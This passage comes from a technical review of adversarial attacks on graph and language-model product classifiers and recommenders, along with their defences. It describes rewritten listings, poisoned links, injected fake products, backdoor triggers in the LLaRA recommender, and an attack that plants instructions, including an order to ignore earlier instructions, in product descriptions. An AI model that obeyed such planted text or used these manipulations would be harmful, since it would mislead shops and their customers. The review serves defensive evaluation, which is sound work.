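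The test set has about 8,310 books, and the attack rewrote the text of about 831. Based on the percentages, Llama labelled about 3,311 books correctly before the attack and mislabelled about 1,356 of those afterwards. It also correctly labelled about 1,106 books that it had mislabelled before. At least 500 of the books that lost their correct label had not been edited.

Randomness is the more likely cause of these changes, though some could come from edited neighbours, whose texts appear in Llama's prompt. An attack designed to cause errors should not correct almost as many labels as it breaks, and the researchers sampled Llama's answers at a temperature of 0.6, which lets the model vary its choice among plausible answers. They fixed the random seed, but that may not prevent this variation when the prompts or their order change. GraphCLIP doesn't sample its answers, and on the same test its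 success rate was 3.0% and its relative drop in accuracy was 2.0%.

Testers can classify the unaltered products twice to measure how often labels change by chance. If 35% of the correct labels become wrong on the second run and 41% become wrong under attack, the attack accounts for about six of those 41 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but a shop that samples its answers would still see labels change by chance.

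#### Altered links and added products

*ZeroGAR* also attacked the same models through the graph. One attack changed up to 10 links for each target book in History, where a book has about 12 links on average. Another added up to 1,800 invented books, or 4.3% of the graph, with texts written by Llama. Neither attack changed the target book's own text. The table gives the relative drops in accuracy, averaged over all six graphs.

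| Type of model | Rewritten texts | Altered links | Added nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-based | 8.28% | 18.37% | 19.22% |
| Graph in words | 21.19% | 3.10% | 0.69% |
| Graph tokens | 20.27% | 2.45% | 7.01% |

Lei and colleagues described this trade-off, and the accuracy of the GNN-based models fell sharply in some cases. On the History dataset, adding 1,800 books cut the accuracy of ZeroG, another GNN-based model, from 37.58% to 4.43%.

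The low averages for the language models combine losses and gains in accuracy. On average, altered links lowered GraphGPT's accuracy by 15.07% and GOFA's by 13.94%, but raised the accuracy of LLaGA, TEA-GLM and UniGTE by 5% to 6%. Llama's accuracy on History rose from 39.84% to as much as 47.47% when the attacker altered links, and to 47.60% when the attacker added books.

The researchers suggest that a language model relies more on a product's own text when the neighbourhood is corrupted. That could raise accuracy only if the genuine neighbours had been misleading the model. This is possible on History, where Llama was wrong about 60% of the books, but higher accuracy under this attack doesn't show that Llama would resist a better attack. The attacker chose the links and designed the added books to fool a GCN, so the attack may have missed what Llama relies on.

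### Whether the old label still fits

*ZeroGAR* instructs the rewriting model to write text that does not belong to the original category. Suppose the garlic press's new description is about a two-person tent. The test still counts Kitchen as correct because that is the category in the Amazon record. It counts Camping as an error, although most people who saw only the new text would also choose Camping.

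This changes what the 21% drop means. *ZeroGAR* reports that language models with stronger backbones, such as Llama and Qwen, lost more than 22% on average, while the older Vicuna lost 16%, and interprets this as greater sensitivity to misleading text. The larger drop could equally mean that the stronger models understand the text better, since a model that understands a description of a tent will put the product in Camping.

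The researchers also ran TextFooler, the word-replacement program from the recommender tests, which tries to preserve meaning. This changed the order of the three groups. Averaged over individual models, the models that receive words lost about 2.4%, the GNN-based models 4.1% and the models with graph tokens 7.3%. With 40% of the Children texts attacked, Llama's accuracy was 28.74%, compared with 17.10% when the texts were rewritten.

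The TextFooler test favors the language models, because the researchers aimed the attack at MiniLM, a small text encoder, and then reused the altered texts on all 13 models. GraphCLIP, which uses MiniLM, fell to 44.30% on History under TextFooler, further than under complete rewriting, although the two attacks also chose their targets differently. An attack that queried Llama directly would probably do more damage, as the attacks in *TrustGLM* did to the models they targeted. Still, the language models lost much more under rewriting than under TextFooler, which suggests that much of the 21% comes from changed meaning.

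If a garlic press's description is changed to that of a camping product, a shop may still want it classified under Kitchen. Moving it to Camping is a mistake about the product, even if it is a sensible response to the text. A better language model might fix a misreading caused by a few odd synonyms, but it won't help against a fluent description of the wrong product. The shop can detect that only by comparing the text with something else, such as the linked products, the photograph or the previous version of the listing.

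Testers can check whether an attack fooled the classifier or changed what the text describes by showing people the altered texts without the originals and asking them to choose a category. Suppose an attack changes the labels of 40 out of 100 listings. If people still choose the old category for 30 of the 40, the classifier mislabeled 30 texts that people could still classify correctly. If they choose the old category for only 5, the classifier mostly did what a human reader would do, and the test measured how much it relies on the seller's text. *TrustGLM* and *ZeroGAR* count both kinds of change as successful attacks. Word replacements need the same check, because swapping enough words can also change what a short listing describes.

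If a test uses only false texts, a classifier can score well by ignoring text altogether. Its accuracy would not drop when the seller describes a tent, but it would also leave the press in Camping after an honest seller corrected a description that had been wrong from the start. To test for this, a tester can give some products a wrong description, restore the true one, and count how many return to the right category.

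## Testing product classification with poisoned training text, false links or added products

If the seller rewrites the garlic press's description before the shop trains its classifier, the classifier learns from the new text. An attacker can also change which products the graph links, or add invented products, without editing any existing description. Ma and colleagues ran the widest test of altered training data, covering both text and links, on their ogbn-products sample and three graphs of academic papers.

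### Training on altered descriptions

The researchers built 24 classifiers by pairing eight ways of turning text into features with three GNNs: the graph convolutional network (GCN), GraphSAGE, and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Two of the eight methods, TAPE and KEA, add explanations or key terms from GPT-3.5. Three take embeddings directly from large models (LLaMA-2, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Linq-Embed-Mistral), and the other three (E5-Large, SimTeG and ModernBert) use smaller language models. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same GNNs older features, which are word counts on the Amazon sample.

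Three programs altered the texts of the labelled training products, about 1,200 products or a tenth of the sample. DeepWordBug adds typos and BertAttack swaps words, and both also appear in the recommender tests. MAYA rewrites phrases and whole sentences. The researchers turned the altered texts into features, trained the GNNs, and measured accuracy on test products with unaltered texts. They assumed an attacker who can see the graph, the texts and the training labels, but not the model. This fits a dataset supplier rather than a seller, who controls only a few of the 1,200 descriptions.

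The table gives the GCN's accuracy on the Amazon sample, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Features | Unaltered text | After BertAttack | After MAYA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 65.95% | 64.37% (2.40%) | 65.03% (1.39%) |
| TAPE | 85.85% | 85.63% (0.24%) | 85.48% (0.42%) |
| E5-Large | 84.96% | 84.13% (0.98%) | 84.03% (1.09%) |
| LLaMA-2 | 83.70% | 83.11% (0.70%) | 82.75% (1.14%) |

On about 9,600 test products, MAYA reduced the number labeled correctly by about 88 for the word-count classifier and about 36 for the TAPE classifier. The two classifiers were already 20 percentage points apart before the attack, so their accuracy after it mostly reflects their accuracy before it. Ma and colleagues call MAYA the most disruptive of the three programs, but BertAttack reduced the word-count classifier's accuracy more here. Typos had almost no effect.

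Ma and colleagues conclude that LLM-enhanced GNNs are more accurate than the baseline and lose a smaller share of their accuracy under attack. Under MAYA, 23 of the 24 LLM-enhanced GNNs lost a smaller share than the baseline on the Amazon sample. On Pubmed, a graph of papers about diabetes, 20 of the 24 lost a larger share than the baseline with the same GNN. With a GCN, for example, E5-Large lost 4.65% of its accuracy and the baseline lost 0.78%.

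Three of the four exceptions on Pubmed involve SimTeG or ModernBert, whose starting scores there look unreliable. Typos barely affected any other classifier on Pubmed, yet they apparently raised ModernBert's accuracy by 2% with a GCN and cut it by 8% with GAT. Excluding SimTeG and ModernBert, 17 of the remaining 18 classifiers lost relatively more accuracy than the baseline. Nearly all the enhanced classifiers were still more accurate after the attack, which supports the claim about accuracy, but whether the claim about relative loss holds depends on the dataset.

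One would expect small losses from this design. A test product in the Amazon sample has fewer than four neighbours on average, and only a tenth of all products had altered texts, so most test products had clean text and clean neighbours. The training labels also stayed correct. If MAYA rephrases the garlic press's description and the label remains Kitchen, the GNN still learns from a correctly labelled kitchen product. Accuracy rose in several cases, and Ma and colleagues suggest that mild alterations could serve as extra training data.

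An attacker who wants one particular wrong label would plant a backdoor instead. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on models that match graph vectors with text. The attacker inserts a fixed phrase into the texts of some training nodes and attaches a small group of planted nodes to each, so the model learns to associate the combination with the attacker's category. Average accuracy might hardly change, so a test like Ma and colleagues' could miss the backdoor.

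### Removing and adding links

In the earlier example, three kitchen neighbours kept the garlic press in Kitchen when its text changed. Suppose its text stays the same, but an attacker replaces its links to the cutting board and the chopping bowl with links to two tents at (0.1, 0.9). The average becomes (0.425, 0.575), and the press moves to Camping. A seller who can add links but not remove them would need to add links to three tents to move it.

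Ma and colleagues poisoned the graph with six attacks that change its links, then trained the GNNs on it. Nettack, SGA and NAG-R each change up to five links of a chosen test product. Mettack, DICE and PGA change links across the whole graph. Mettack estimates how each change would affect the trained model, while DICE deletes links within a category and adds links between categories. PGA concentrates its changes on the products it identifies as easiest to get misclassified.

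The table shows relative drops in accuracy on the Amazon sample at the larger of the two budgets.

| Attack | Links changed | Word counts, GCN | TAPE, GCN | TAPE, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 5 per target | 11.28% | 3.42% | 1.29% |
| SGA | 5 per target | 10.32% | 7.65% | 2.47% |
| NAG-R | 5 per target | 8.27% | 1.40% | 0.83% |
| Mettack | 20% of the graph, about 4,400 | 3.29% | 1.84% | 0.23% |
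| DICE | 40% of the graph, about 8,800 | 15.98% | 5.60% | 1.10% |
| PGA | 20% of the graph, about 4,400 | 1.03% | 1.48% | 0.69% |

TAPE is one of the two best feature-generation methods, so its results overstate how well the others do. Five of the eight enhanced GCNs had larger relative losses than the word-count baseline under SGA, and all eight did under PGA.

Link attacks generally did more harm than text attacks. In the worst case, on the graph of recent papers, SGA cut accuracy on its targets from 76.07% to 24.46% for a GCN with LLaMA-2 features and from 68.49% to 24.75% for the baseline GCN. But the sizes of the attacks aren't comparable, because DICE changed 8,800 links and the text attacks changed 1,200 descriptions, and there is no obvious way to equate a link with a description. On the Amazon sample, changing 4,400 links with PGA hurt the baseline GCN less than BertAttack's word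 swaps did.

False links also have an advantage over altered training texts because they remain in the graph when the GNN classifies the test products, and the three targeted attacks attach them directly to those products. Altered training texts belong to other products, and the GNN dilutes their effect by combining them with clean neighbours.

Ma and colleagues add that link attacks make linked nodes less similar, and that language-model features preserve this similarity better. Their Pubmed figures only partly support this. LLaMA-2's features made linked papers about twice as similar as the baseline's did, yet with a GCN, LLaMA-2 lost 16.87% under Mettack and the baseline lost 14.02%. The features from TAPE and E5-Large carry far more information about a paper's category than the others do. A classifier whose features nearly reveal the category relies less on neighbours, so it loses less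 when the links are false.

GraphSAGE was the sturdiest GNN for a similar reason, since false links cannot dilute the product's own features.

The researchers also calculated how many link deletions each predicted label was guaranteed to survive, using predictions made after deleting 40% of the links at random, 10,000 times. With word-count features, 34.23% of products in the Amazon sample had a correct label guaranteed to survive at least one deletion, compared with 73.44% with TAPE. The word-count figure for Pubmed is also 34.23%, so one of the two may be a copying error. The guarantee covers deleted links but not added ones, which a seller with a few accounts could realistically create.

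*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* reports results for SGA, a link attack applied after training on four Amazon graphs. The accuracy of standard GNNs collapsed, while a classifier that retrieves relevant products instead of relying on the given links reached 79.3% on History and 80.3% on Photo. The comparison omits accuracy on the unaltered graphs, so the relative drop can't be calculated from it.

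### Whether memorised products explain the robustness

The baseline did better relative to the enhanced classifiers on the graph of papers from 2023 or later than on the older graphs. This fits the concern that the language models had memorised the older datasets.

To test whether leaked answers explained the robustness, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned E5-Large on the recent papers, drawing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training examples from the test data. They then attacked the links with Mettack, DICE and PGA. More overlap raised accuracy, but the relative drop under attack barely changed, and the enhanced classifiers kept their advantage at zero overlap. They conclude that the robustness comes mainly from using language-model features, not from leaked answers.

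The result is good evidence for E5-Large and link attacks, but weaker evidence about altered Amazon text. Memorised products would matter most when an attacker alters the description, and the overlap test altered no descriptions. It also used a small encoder, whereas TAPE relies on GPT-3.5, which is much more likely to have memorised facts about famous products. A direct test would attack listings that first appeared after the language model's training ended. The recent papers provide such a test for GPT-3.5, and on them TAPE's relative drop under MAYA was 4.22%, against 7.93% for the baseline. They don't provide one for ModernBert, which came out in December 2024.

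### Changing text and links together

Ma and colleagues also trained classifiers on data with both false text (MAYA) and false links (Mettack). On the Amazon sample, the combined loss was close to the sum of the separate losses. For E5-Large with a GCN, performance fell by 0.93 percentage points with MAYA, 1.73 with Mettack and 2.44 with both. On Pubmed, the combined loss was larger than the sum, with drops of 4.33, 8.35 and 15.98 points respectively. The researchers designed the two attacks separately, so the false text was not written to agree with the false links.

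In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BadGraph, which changes a product's links and title so that they agree with each other. They made the changes after training, without querying the classifiers under attack. For each target, a GNN first picks five products that are very unlike it. DeepSeek-V3 then chooses the least related of the five as a false neighbour and the target's closest genuine neighbour for removal. It also rewrites the target's title to include a keyword that reflects the false neighbour's category. For example, if the false neighbour of a garlic press is a tent, the press loses its link to a cutting board, gains one to the tent, and gets a title with a camping word in it. The attack costs about $0.0009 per target.

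The Amazon test used 1,000 target products from an ogbn-products subset of 54,025. The table gives accuracy on those targets. (TF-IDF is a weighted form of word counting.)

| Classifier | Unaltered | Title only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, TF-IDF | 86.48% | 81.20% | 81.90% | 69.04% |
| GCN, TAPE | 89.44% | 86.44% | 88.56% | 75.74% |
| GraphSAGE, TF-IDF | 83.94% | 70.14% | 71.02% | 50.06% |
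| GraphSAGE, TAPE | 90.22% | 81.06% | 89.58% | 66.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3, given text and links in words | 77.10% | 60.20% | 75.20% | 55.80% |

For every GNN in the table, the joint attack reduced accuracy by more than the two separate attacks added together. Chen and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the title and the link used the same false neighbours by giving them different ones. On Cora, a graph of academic papers, GraphSAGE's accuracy under attack was 62.59% with different neighbours, compared with 39.93% with the same ones.

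GraphSAGE lost more than the GCN from an altered title, which fits its design. With TF-IDF features, it also lost more from altered links, although it was the most robust GNN in Ma and colleagues' tests. The results may differ because their GraphSAGE trained on the false links and could learn to rely less on neighbours, while BadGraph added false links to its targets only after training.

Two design choices make the title attack look stronger than it would be in many shops. If a product had a name, the classifiers received only that name, so one new word could be a fifth of the text. DeepSeek-V3 was also instructed to move the title towards the other category, so some of the old labels may no longer have fitted the new titles.

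Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *S-GAP*, argue that earlier attacks produce links that look implausible beside the altered text, so a graph language model can disregard them more easily. In their method, an agent writes a single plan for the text and the links, stating which part of the target's topic to keep and what foreign material to add. It revises the plan after testing the result on a surrogate GNN. Across four datasets and three graph language models, this raised the attack success rate by 7.02% on average over the strongest rival methods. S-GAP also makes its changes after training and does not query the real classifier.

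### Adding whole products

A seller usually cannot edit a rival's listing but can create new listings. The attacker can write any text for a new product and needs only enough purchases or page views to link it to a target.

*Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces WTGIA, an attack that adds invented nodes to the graph after training. The program represents each node as a list of 500 vocabulary words, each marked present or absent. Starting with every word absent, it switches on the words that most increase the errors of a surrogate GNN, up to a limit, and uses the same surrogate to choose the node's links. A language model then writes a text containing the chosen words. With an open model such as Llama, the program also blocks the remaining vocabulary words during writing. If the text leaves out chosen words, the program prompts the model for corrections and keeps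 the version that includes the most of them.

A defence that ignores links between dissimilar nodes limits how foreign the added text can be. Suppose the target's text uses $k$ vocabulary words, the added text uses $m$, and the defence demands a cosine similarity above $c$. If $a$ of the added words are shared with the target, the similarity is $a/\sqrt{km}$, so at least $c\sqrt{km}$ words must be shared, leaving at most

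$$b = \lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \rfloor$$

words from other categories. If the garlic press's description uses 25 vocabulary words, an added listing also uses 25, and the threshold is 0.2, then 5 must be kitchen words and 20 can be about camping. With 100 words in the added listing, 90 can be about camping. A longer text therefore lets an attacker hide more, in theory.

In practice the language model cannot fit so many prescribed words into readable prose. As the required number rose, the texts left out more of them, and on Cora and another paper graph the attack was strongest at about 50 words and then weakened. Across methods on Cora, attacks that produced more readable text also reduced accuracy less. An attack that set the invented nodes' vectors directly cut a GCN's accuracy from 87% to 31%. When Lei and colleagues used a model to turn optimised vectors back into text, accuracy fell only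 to about 66%, and the text was incoherent. When GPT-3.5 wrote misleading papers from a prompt alone, the texts were readable and accuracy was still about 81%.

WTGIA did much better than either text method when the classifier used word counts, cutting accuracy on Cora from 86.48% to 48.32%. When the classifier used a different text encoder, the same attack cut accuracy only from 87.19% to 78.15%. The attacker added 60 papers with 20 links each, increasing the number of links by 23%. All these tests used academic papers and Reddit data, not Amazon products.

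In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested their attack, ATAG-LLM, on the Amazon History graph and a sample of 8,886 products from the Amazon Fitness graph. ATAG-LLM also adds products after training. GPT-4o-mini writes several candidate texts that stay within the shop's categories, and the program keeps the one least similar to the target and its most influential neighbours. Each added product gets one link. The attackers know the categories of only a tenth of the test products and train their surrogate GNN on those.

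The table gives the attack success rate with 20 added products for each target. EGNNGuard is a GNN that ignores links between dissimilar nodes.

| Added text | History, GCN | History, EGNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTGIA | 20.0% | 14.0% | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| On-topic text from a language model, not tailored to the target | 36.7% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.5% |
| ATAG-LLM | 36.2% | 51.2% | 91.1% | 93.9% |

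On History with a GCN, tailored text did no better than untailored text. The attack's effect there probably came mostly from the number of added products, since 20 of them outnumber the dozen or so genuine neighbours of an average book. Tailoring helped greatly on Fitness, where the texts are short titles, and ATAG-LLM reached a 73.2% success rate there with only five added products per target. Each experiment used only about 70 to 80 targets per run, all classified correctly before the attack.

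Lyu and colleagues attribute WTGIA's weak results to its dependence on a surrogate with few labels. The classifiers' use of a BERT text encoder instead of word counts also worked against it, as did giving each added product one link instead of 10 or more. The experiment can't show which of the three mattered most. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) avoids relying on a surrogate by querying the target classifier while designing the invented nodes, and it beat 12 other methods against LLM-enhanced GNNs. To do the same, a seller would have to create listings and wait for the shop to reclassify its products after each attempt.

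### Why the results disagree

Altering 1,200 training texts lowered the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' most accurate Amazon classifier, TAPE with GraphSAGE, by at most 0.72%. In *TrustGLM*, altering a product's own text changed up to 37% of one graph language model's correct labels, and Guo and colleagues changed more than half of the labels on History when the classifier ignored links. In *ZeroGAR*, the language models lost about a fifth of their accuracy and the GNNs lost much less. The tests measured different things, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

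| Test | When the data changed | Altered text that reached the classifier | How the attacker chose the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Before training | Texts of other, labelled products | Without the victim model |
| *TrustGLM* | After training | The product's own text | By querying the victim |
| *ZeroGAR* | After training | The product's own text, and sometimes its neighbours' | Without the victim model |
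| BadGraph, title attack | After training | The product's own title | Without the victim model |
| ATAG-LLM | After training | Texts of added neighbours | With a surrogate |

Ma and colleagues tested how well a GNN learns when some training examples are bad, while most of the others changed the text of the products being classified. A GNN that averages over neighbours also dilutes the changed text, unlike a plain network or a language model that reads the description. An attacker who can query the target model can keep the words that fool it. Words chosen using another model often lose their effect, as happened with WTGIA when the text encoder changed. The measures are also hard to compare, because Ma and colleagues averaged over thousands of unattacked products, while *TrustGLM* counted only attacked ones.

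One experiment could vary the three causes separately. A tester could take the History graph, encode all texts with one frozen model, and choose 500 test books that every classifier labels correctly. The same word-swapping program would make all the edits and change at most a tenth of the words in each text.

The tester would place the edits in one of three positions: in 500 labelled training books, in the 500 test books after training, or in the 500 test books before training, so that the GNN trains on a graph that contains the edited books without their labels. The last position corresponds to a seller who edits a listing shortly before the shop retrains. For each position, the tester would attack a plain network that receives only the book's own text, a GCN and GraphSAGE. The program would choose its words by querying either the classifier under attack or a GCN with word-count features.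 That makes 18 combinations, each with several training runs. For edits made before training, the classifier under attack doesn't exist yet, so the program would query a copy trained on clean data, and the tester would then train a new one on the altered texts.

For each combination, the tester would count how many of the 500 test books lose their correct label, then subtract the number that lose it when the same classifier is retrained on unaltered text. If querying the victim and editing test books after training changed 60% of the plain network's labels and 15% of the GCN's, while editing training books changed 1% for both, Ma and colleagues' small losses would come mainly from which books were altered. If the plain network's 60% fell to 20% with words chosen on the other model, much of the apparent robustness in transferred tests would come from weak attacks. Repeating the runs with three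 quarters of the links deleted would show how much of the GCN's protection depends on History's dozen neighbours per book.

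## Choosing defences and testing them

A shop that expects altered listings can correct the text before it reaches the model, hold back suspicious listings, train the model on altered examples, repair the purchase data around a product, or limit how often sellers can edit. Each defence also affects honest listings, which are presumably the large majority, so one that halves the damage from an attack can still leave the shop worse off if it slightly worsens every other recommendation.

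To judge this, a tester needs the system's score in four conditions: with and without the attack, and in each case with and without the defence. Suppose the defence raises accuracy by $G$ points on attacked cases and lowers it by $C$ points on the rest. If a share $q$ of cases is under attack, average accuracy improves only when

$$qG > (1-q)\,C, \quad\text{which means}\quad q > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

With a gain of 20 points and a cost of 2, the defence pays off once more than 9% of cases are under attack. (The formula counts every point equally. A shop that minds a manipulated recommendation more than an ordinary miss would accept a lower share.)

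### Correcting titles before they reach the model

Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest repair, asking GPT-3.5 to correct spelling, grammar and substituted words in the titles they had altered to attack RecFormer. They then measured the products' exposure again. These are the results for Beauty, on the general version of RecFormer.

| Attack | Original title | Altered title | Corrected title | Share of the gain removed |
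|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 0.458% | 2.134% | 0.587% | 92% |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 0.458% | 1.654% | 0.601% | 88% |
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 0.458% | 2.844% | 2.012% | 35% |
| BertAttack (word swaps) | 0.458% | 2.705% | 2.043% | 29% |

On the Sports data, the correction removed only 3% of TextFooler's gain. TextFooler replaces whole words, so the original word can't be recovered from its spelling, as it can with a typo. In one example, TextFooler's changes made a children's tablet sound like a table, which raised its exposure from 0.76% to 7.68%. GPT-3.5 treated a different odd word in the title as the error and changed the title to describe a table for dogs, and exposure fell only to 7.56%.

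The researchers report that the correction doesn't affect overall recommendation quality. As they describe it, though, GPT-3.5 corrected the altered titles, which belonged to a tenth of the products. A shop doesn't know which titles were altered, so it would have to correct all of them.

Ning and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence against their backdoor in the recommender LLaRA, using a language model to reword every title in the candidate list. This cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to about 2–10% when the trigger was a few characters long. But when no product had a trigger, paraphrasing lowered the share of correct first choices by 10 to 22 percentage points. Paraphrasing often left word triggers intact, and on the video game data they still worked in at least 77% of cases.

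Much of that loss may occur because LLaRA was trained on the original titles and then received paraphrased ones. A shop could reduce this mismatch by paraphrasing its whole catalogue before training and continuing to paraphrase titles afterwards. A test of this approach should also count how many honest titles lose a correct fact, such as a brand name or a size. The correcting model also receives the seller's raw text, so it might follow an instruction hidden in a title.

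### Detecting suspicious listings

P-Scanner, the detector that Ning and colleagues built against the same backdoor, is a language model that checks each title and removes flagged products from the candidate list. They trained it on Netflix film titles, adding invented triggers to about two thirds of them. A second language model made the triggers sound more natural, and its training favoured triggers that the scanner missed. They trained the two models in alternation, so the scanner's training examples kept getting harder.

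The researchers then tested the scanner on music, films and video games, with triggers they had chosen in advance.

| Trigger | Attack success without the scanner | With the scanner | Loss of correct first choices when no trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few characters | 96–100% | 0–0.1% | 2–9 points |
| A word | 98–100% | 15–52% | 1–7 points |

With the scanner in place, sentence triggers worked at most 9% of the time on the film and music data. Adding an instruction to LLaRA's prompt to watch for altered titles did almost nothing, and attacks with a character trigger on the music data still succeeded 99% of the time.

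The researchers combine the benefit and the cost into one score that gives a point of attack success the same weight as a point of recommendation quality. That favours the scanner, because the score assumes an attack in every list. Take the worst case in the table, a loss of 9.4 points on the music data, and suppose that one candidate list in a hundred contains a triggered product. In 10,000 lists, the scanner would block about 99 attacks and lose about 930 correct first choices. On the video game data, where the smallest loss was 2.1 points, it would lose about 200. (The music test had only 122 users, so the 9.4 points come from about 11 people.)

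Amazon titles would probably be harder for it. A scanner trained on film titles may mistake model numbers and pack sizes for triggers.

#### When most flags are wrong

Detectors look much better in a balanced test than in a shop. Suppose a detector catches 95% of manipulated listings and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 listings are manipulated, it flags 95 of the 100 manipulated listings and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of listings that are manipulated, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest listings it flags, then

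$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Manipulated share of 10,000 listings | Manipulated listings flagged | Honest listings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

If 1% of listings are manipulated and the detector catches 95% of them, it can flag no more than about 0.96% of honest listings if half of its flags are to be right. Lowering the false-flag rate therefore raises that share far more than catching the last 5% of manipulated listings would.

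A second detector would remove most of the wrong flags if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags and 25 of the 495 wrong ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. But two language models are likely to misjudge many of the same titles, so a tester should measure how well they work together.

The shop can estimate the manipulated share by having people check a random sample, but if the share is 1%, a sample of 1,000 listings would contain about ten manipulated ones and could easily contain four or sixteen. Removing 495 honest listings because they were flagged would be very damaging, but ranking them by their previous titles until someone has checked the new ones would harm the sellers much less.

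#### GuardAgent

Yang and colleagues designed GuardAgent to detect manipulated text in language-model recommenders using a list of written rules. In each training step, GPT-3.5 receives an honest title and a manipulated one and chooses which is manipulated. After three wrong choices, GPT-5 compares the failed pairs and rewrites the rules. To check a new title, GPT-5 applies the rules and looks at the three most similar titles from training, together with their correct answers.

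During training, exactly one title in each pair is manipulated, so a model can choose correctly by picking the title that looks worse, even if both look fine or both look odd. A shop has to judge a single title that may not be manipulated. GuardAgent does judge a single title in its final prompt, but the test data still come from the pairs, and the reported figures are consistent with a set in which half of the titles are manipulated. On Amazon's Musical Instruments data, GuardAgent caught 88% of the manipulated titles and flagged 3% of the unmanipulated ones. With equal numbers of each, 97% of the flagged titles would be manipulated, which matches the reported figure.

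The last column of this table recalculates that share for a shop where 1% of titles are manipulated. The results are approximate because they use published rates with only two decimal places.

| Detector | Manipulated titles caught | Honest titles flagged | Flags that are right, half manipulated (reported) | Flags that are right, 1% manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 97% | 23% |
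| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 94% | 14% |
| Language model without examples | 32% | 2% | 95% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 60% | 8% | 89% | 7% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 67% | 2% |

GuardAgent is still the best of these, but about three of every four of its flags would be wrong. Amazon scans billions of attempted changes to product pages a day, and a 3% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 30 million of every billion honest changes.

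The perplexity filter is almost useless, partly because manipulated text doesn't always have higher perplexity. When Zhang and colleagues altered Sports and Toys titles with TextFooler in the earlier attack study, the average perplexity fell slightly.

Two choices in the test data affect what GuardAgent's figures mean. The researchers included only manipulated titles that had raised a product's exposure, which is reasonable for measuring missed attacks. But the honest titles are the originals of attacked products, so the test contains no honest rewrites. One of the six attacks has ChatGPT rewrite a title to make it more attractive, which many honest sellers also do. A detector that flagged all such titles could score as accurate on this test, but a shop that used it would punish sellers for using a writing tool. Adding the honest rewrites from the control condition described earlier would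 show whether a detector makes this mistake.

Training and testing also used the same six attack programs, applied to different titles. The researchers then tested a new attack, DrunkAgent, which plants instructions in product descriptions to disturb a recommender's memory, and GuardAgent detected every case. The printed example is an easy case because it contains long runs of exclamation marks and an order to ignore earlier instructions. GuardAgent did worse on word swaps than on typos or whole-title changes such as the ChatGPT rewrites.

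### Training on altered examples

Training a model on altered text with the correct labels may help it classify other altered text correctly. *TrustGLM* tested this by attacking the training texts with TextHoaxer, adding the successful attacks to the training data and retraining two graph language models. The results are for Cora, a graph of academic papers, and there is no equivalent test on Amazon data.

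| Model | Unaltered text, before retraining | Under attack, before retraining | Under attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 87.82% | 46.74% | 67.88% |
| GraphPrompter | 67.71% | 41.51% | 49.82% |

LLaGA recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost, and GraphPrompter about a third. This comparison omits the retrained models' accuracy on unaltered text, so $C$ in the formula above is unknown. The samples are also small. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 542 papers, and each of the three rounds attacked a tenth of the correctly classified ones, or about 48 for LLaGA. Because the same program produced both the training examples and the test attacks, the models might recover less accuracy against attacks from another program.

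#### Adversarial training on vectors

For attacks that change links, *TrustGLM* used adversarial training, which moves the model's input slightly in the direction that increases its error and then trains on the result. The one-step version, FGSM, computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $\mathcal{L}$ the error and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. PGD repeats smaller steps. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the garlic press's vector might move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15).

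On ogbn-products, GraphPrompter and LLaGA both did substantially worse after FGSM training. On Cora, FGSM training helped GraphPrompter but lowered LLaGA's accuracy under Nettack from 50.00% to 47.60%, and PGD training lowered it to 36.53%.

A likely reason is that the training changes are much smaller than the real ones. If an attacker replaces the press's link to the cutting board with a link to a tent at (0.1, 0.9), the average of its three neighbours jumps from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.47, 0.53). Training on steps of 0.05 doesn't prepare a model for a change that large. Nobody has tested this explanation here, but a tester could train on graphs with some links replaced to check it.

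#### Training on shuffled categories

The clearest figures for Amazon data are about the list of categories in the prompt. *TrustGLM* retrained the models with this list shuffled for each example.

| Data and model | Normal order, standard training | Normal order, shuffled training | Shuffled order, standard training | Shuffled order, shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, GraphPrompter | 78.31% | 74.22% | 57.78% | 76.30% |
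| ogbn-products, GraphPrompter | 79.98% | 77.26% | 63.66% | 77.46% |
| Computers, LLaGA | 87.41% | 87.36% | 81.85% | 87.51% |
| ogbn-products, LLaGA | 73.08% | 73.42% | 73.42% | 72.18% |

On Computers, the training raises GraphPrompter's score by 18.5 points when the order changes and lowers it by 4.1 when it doesn't, so it helps on average if the order changes in more than 18% of cases. The shop writes this list itself, so it can avoid the problem by keeping the order fixed.

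### Repairing purchase histories and links

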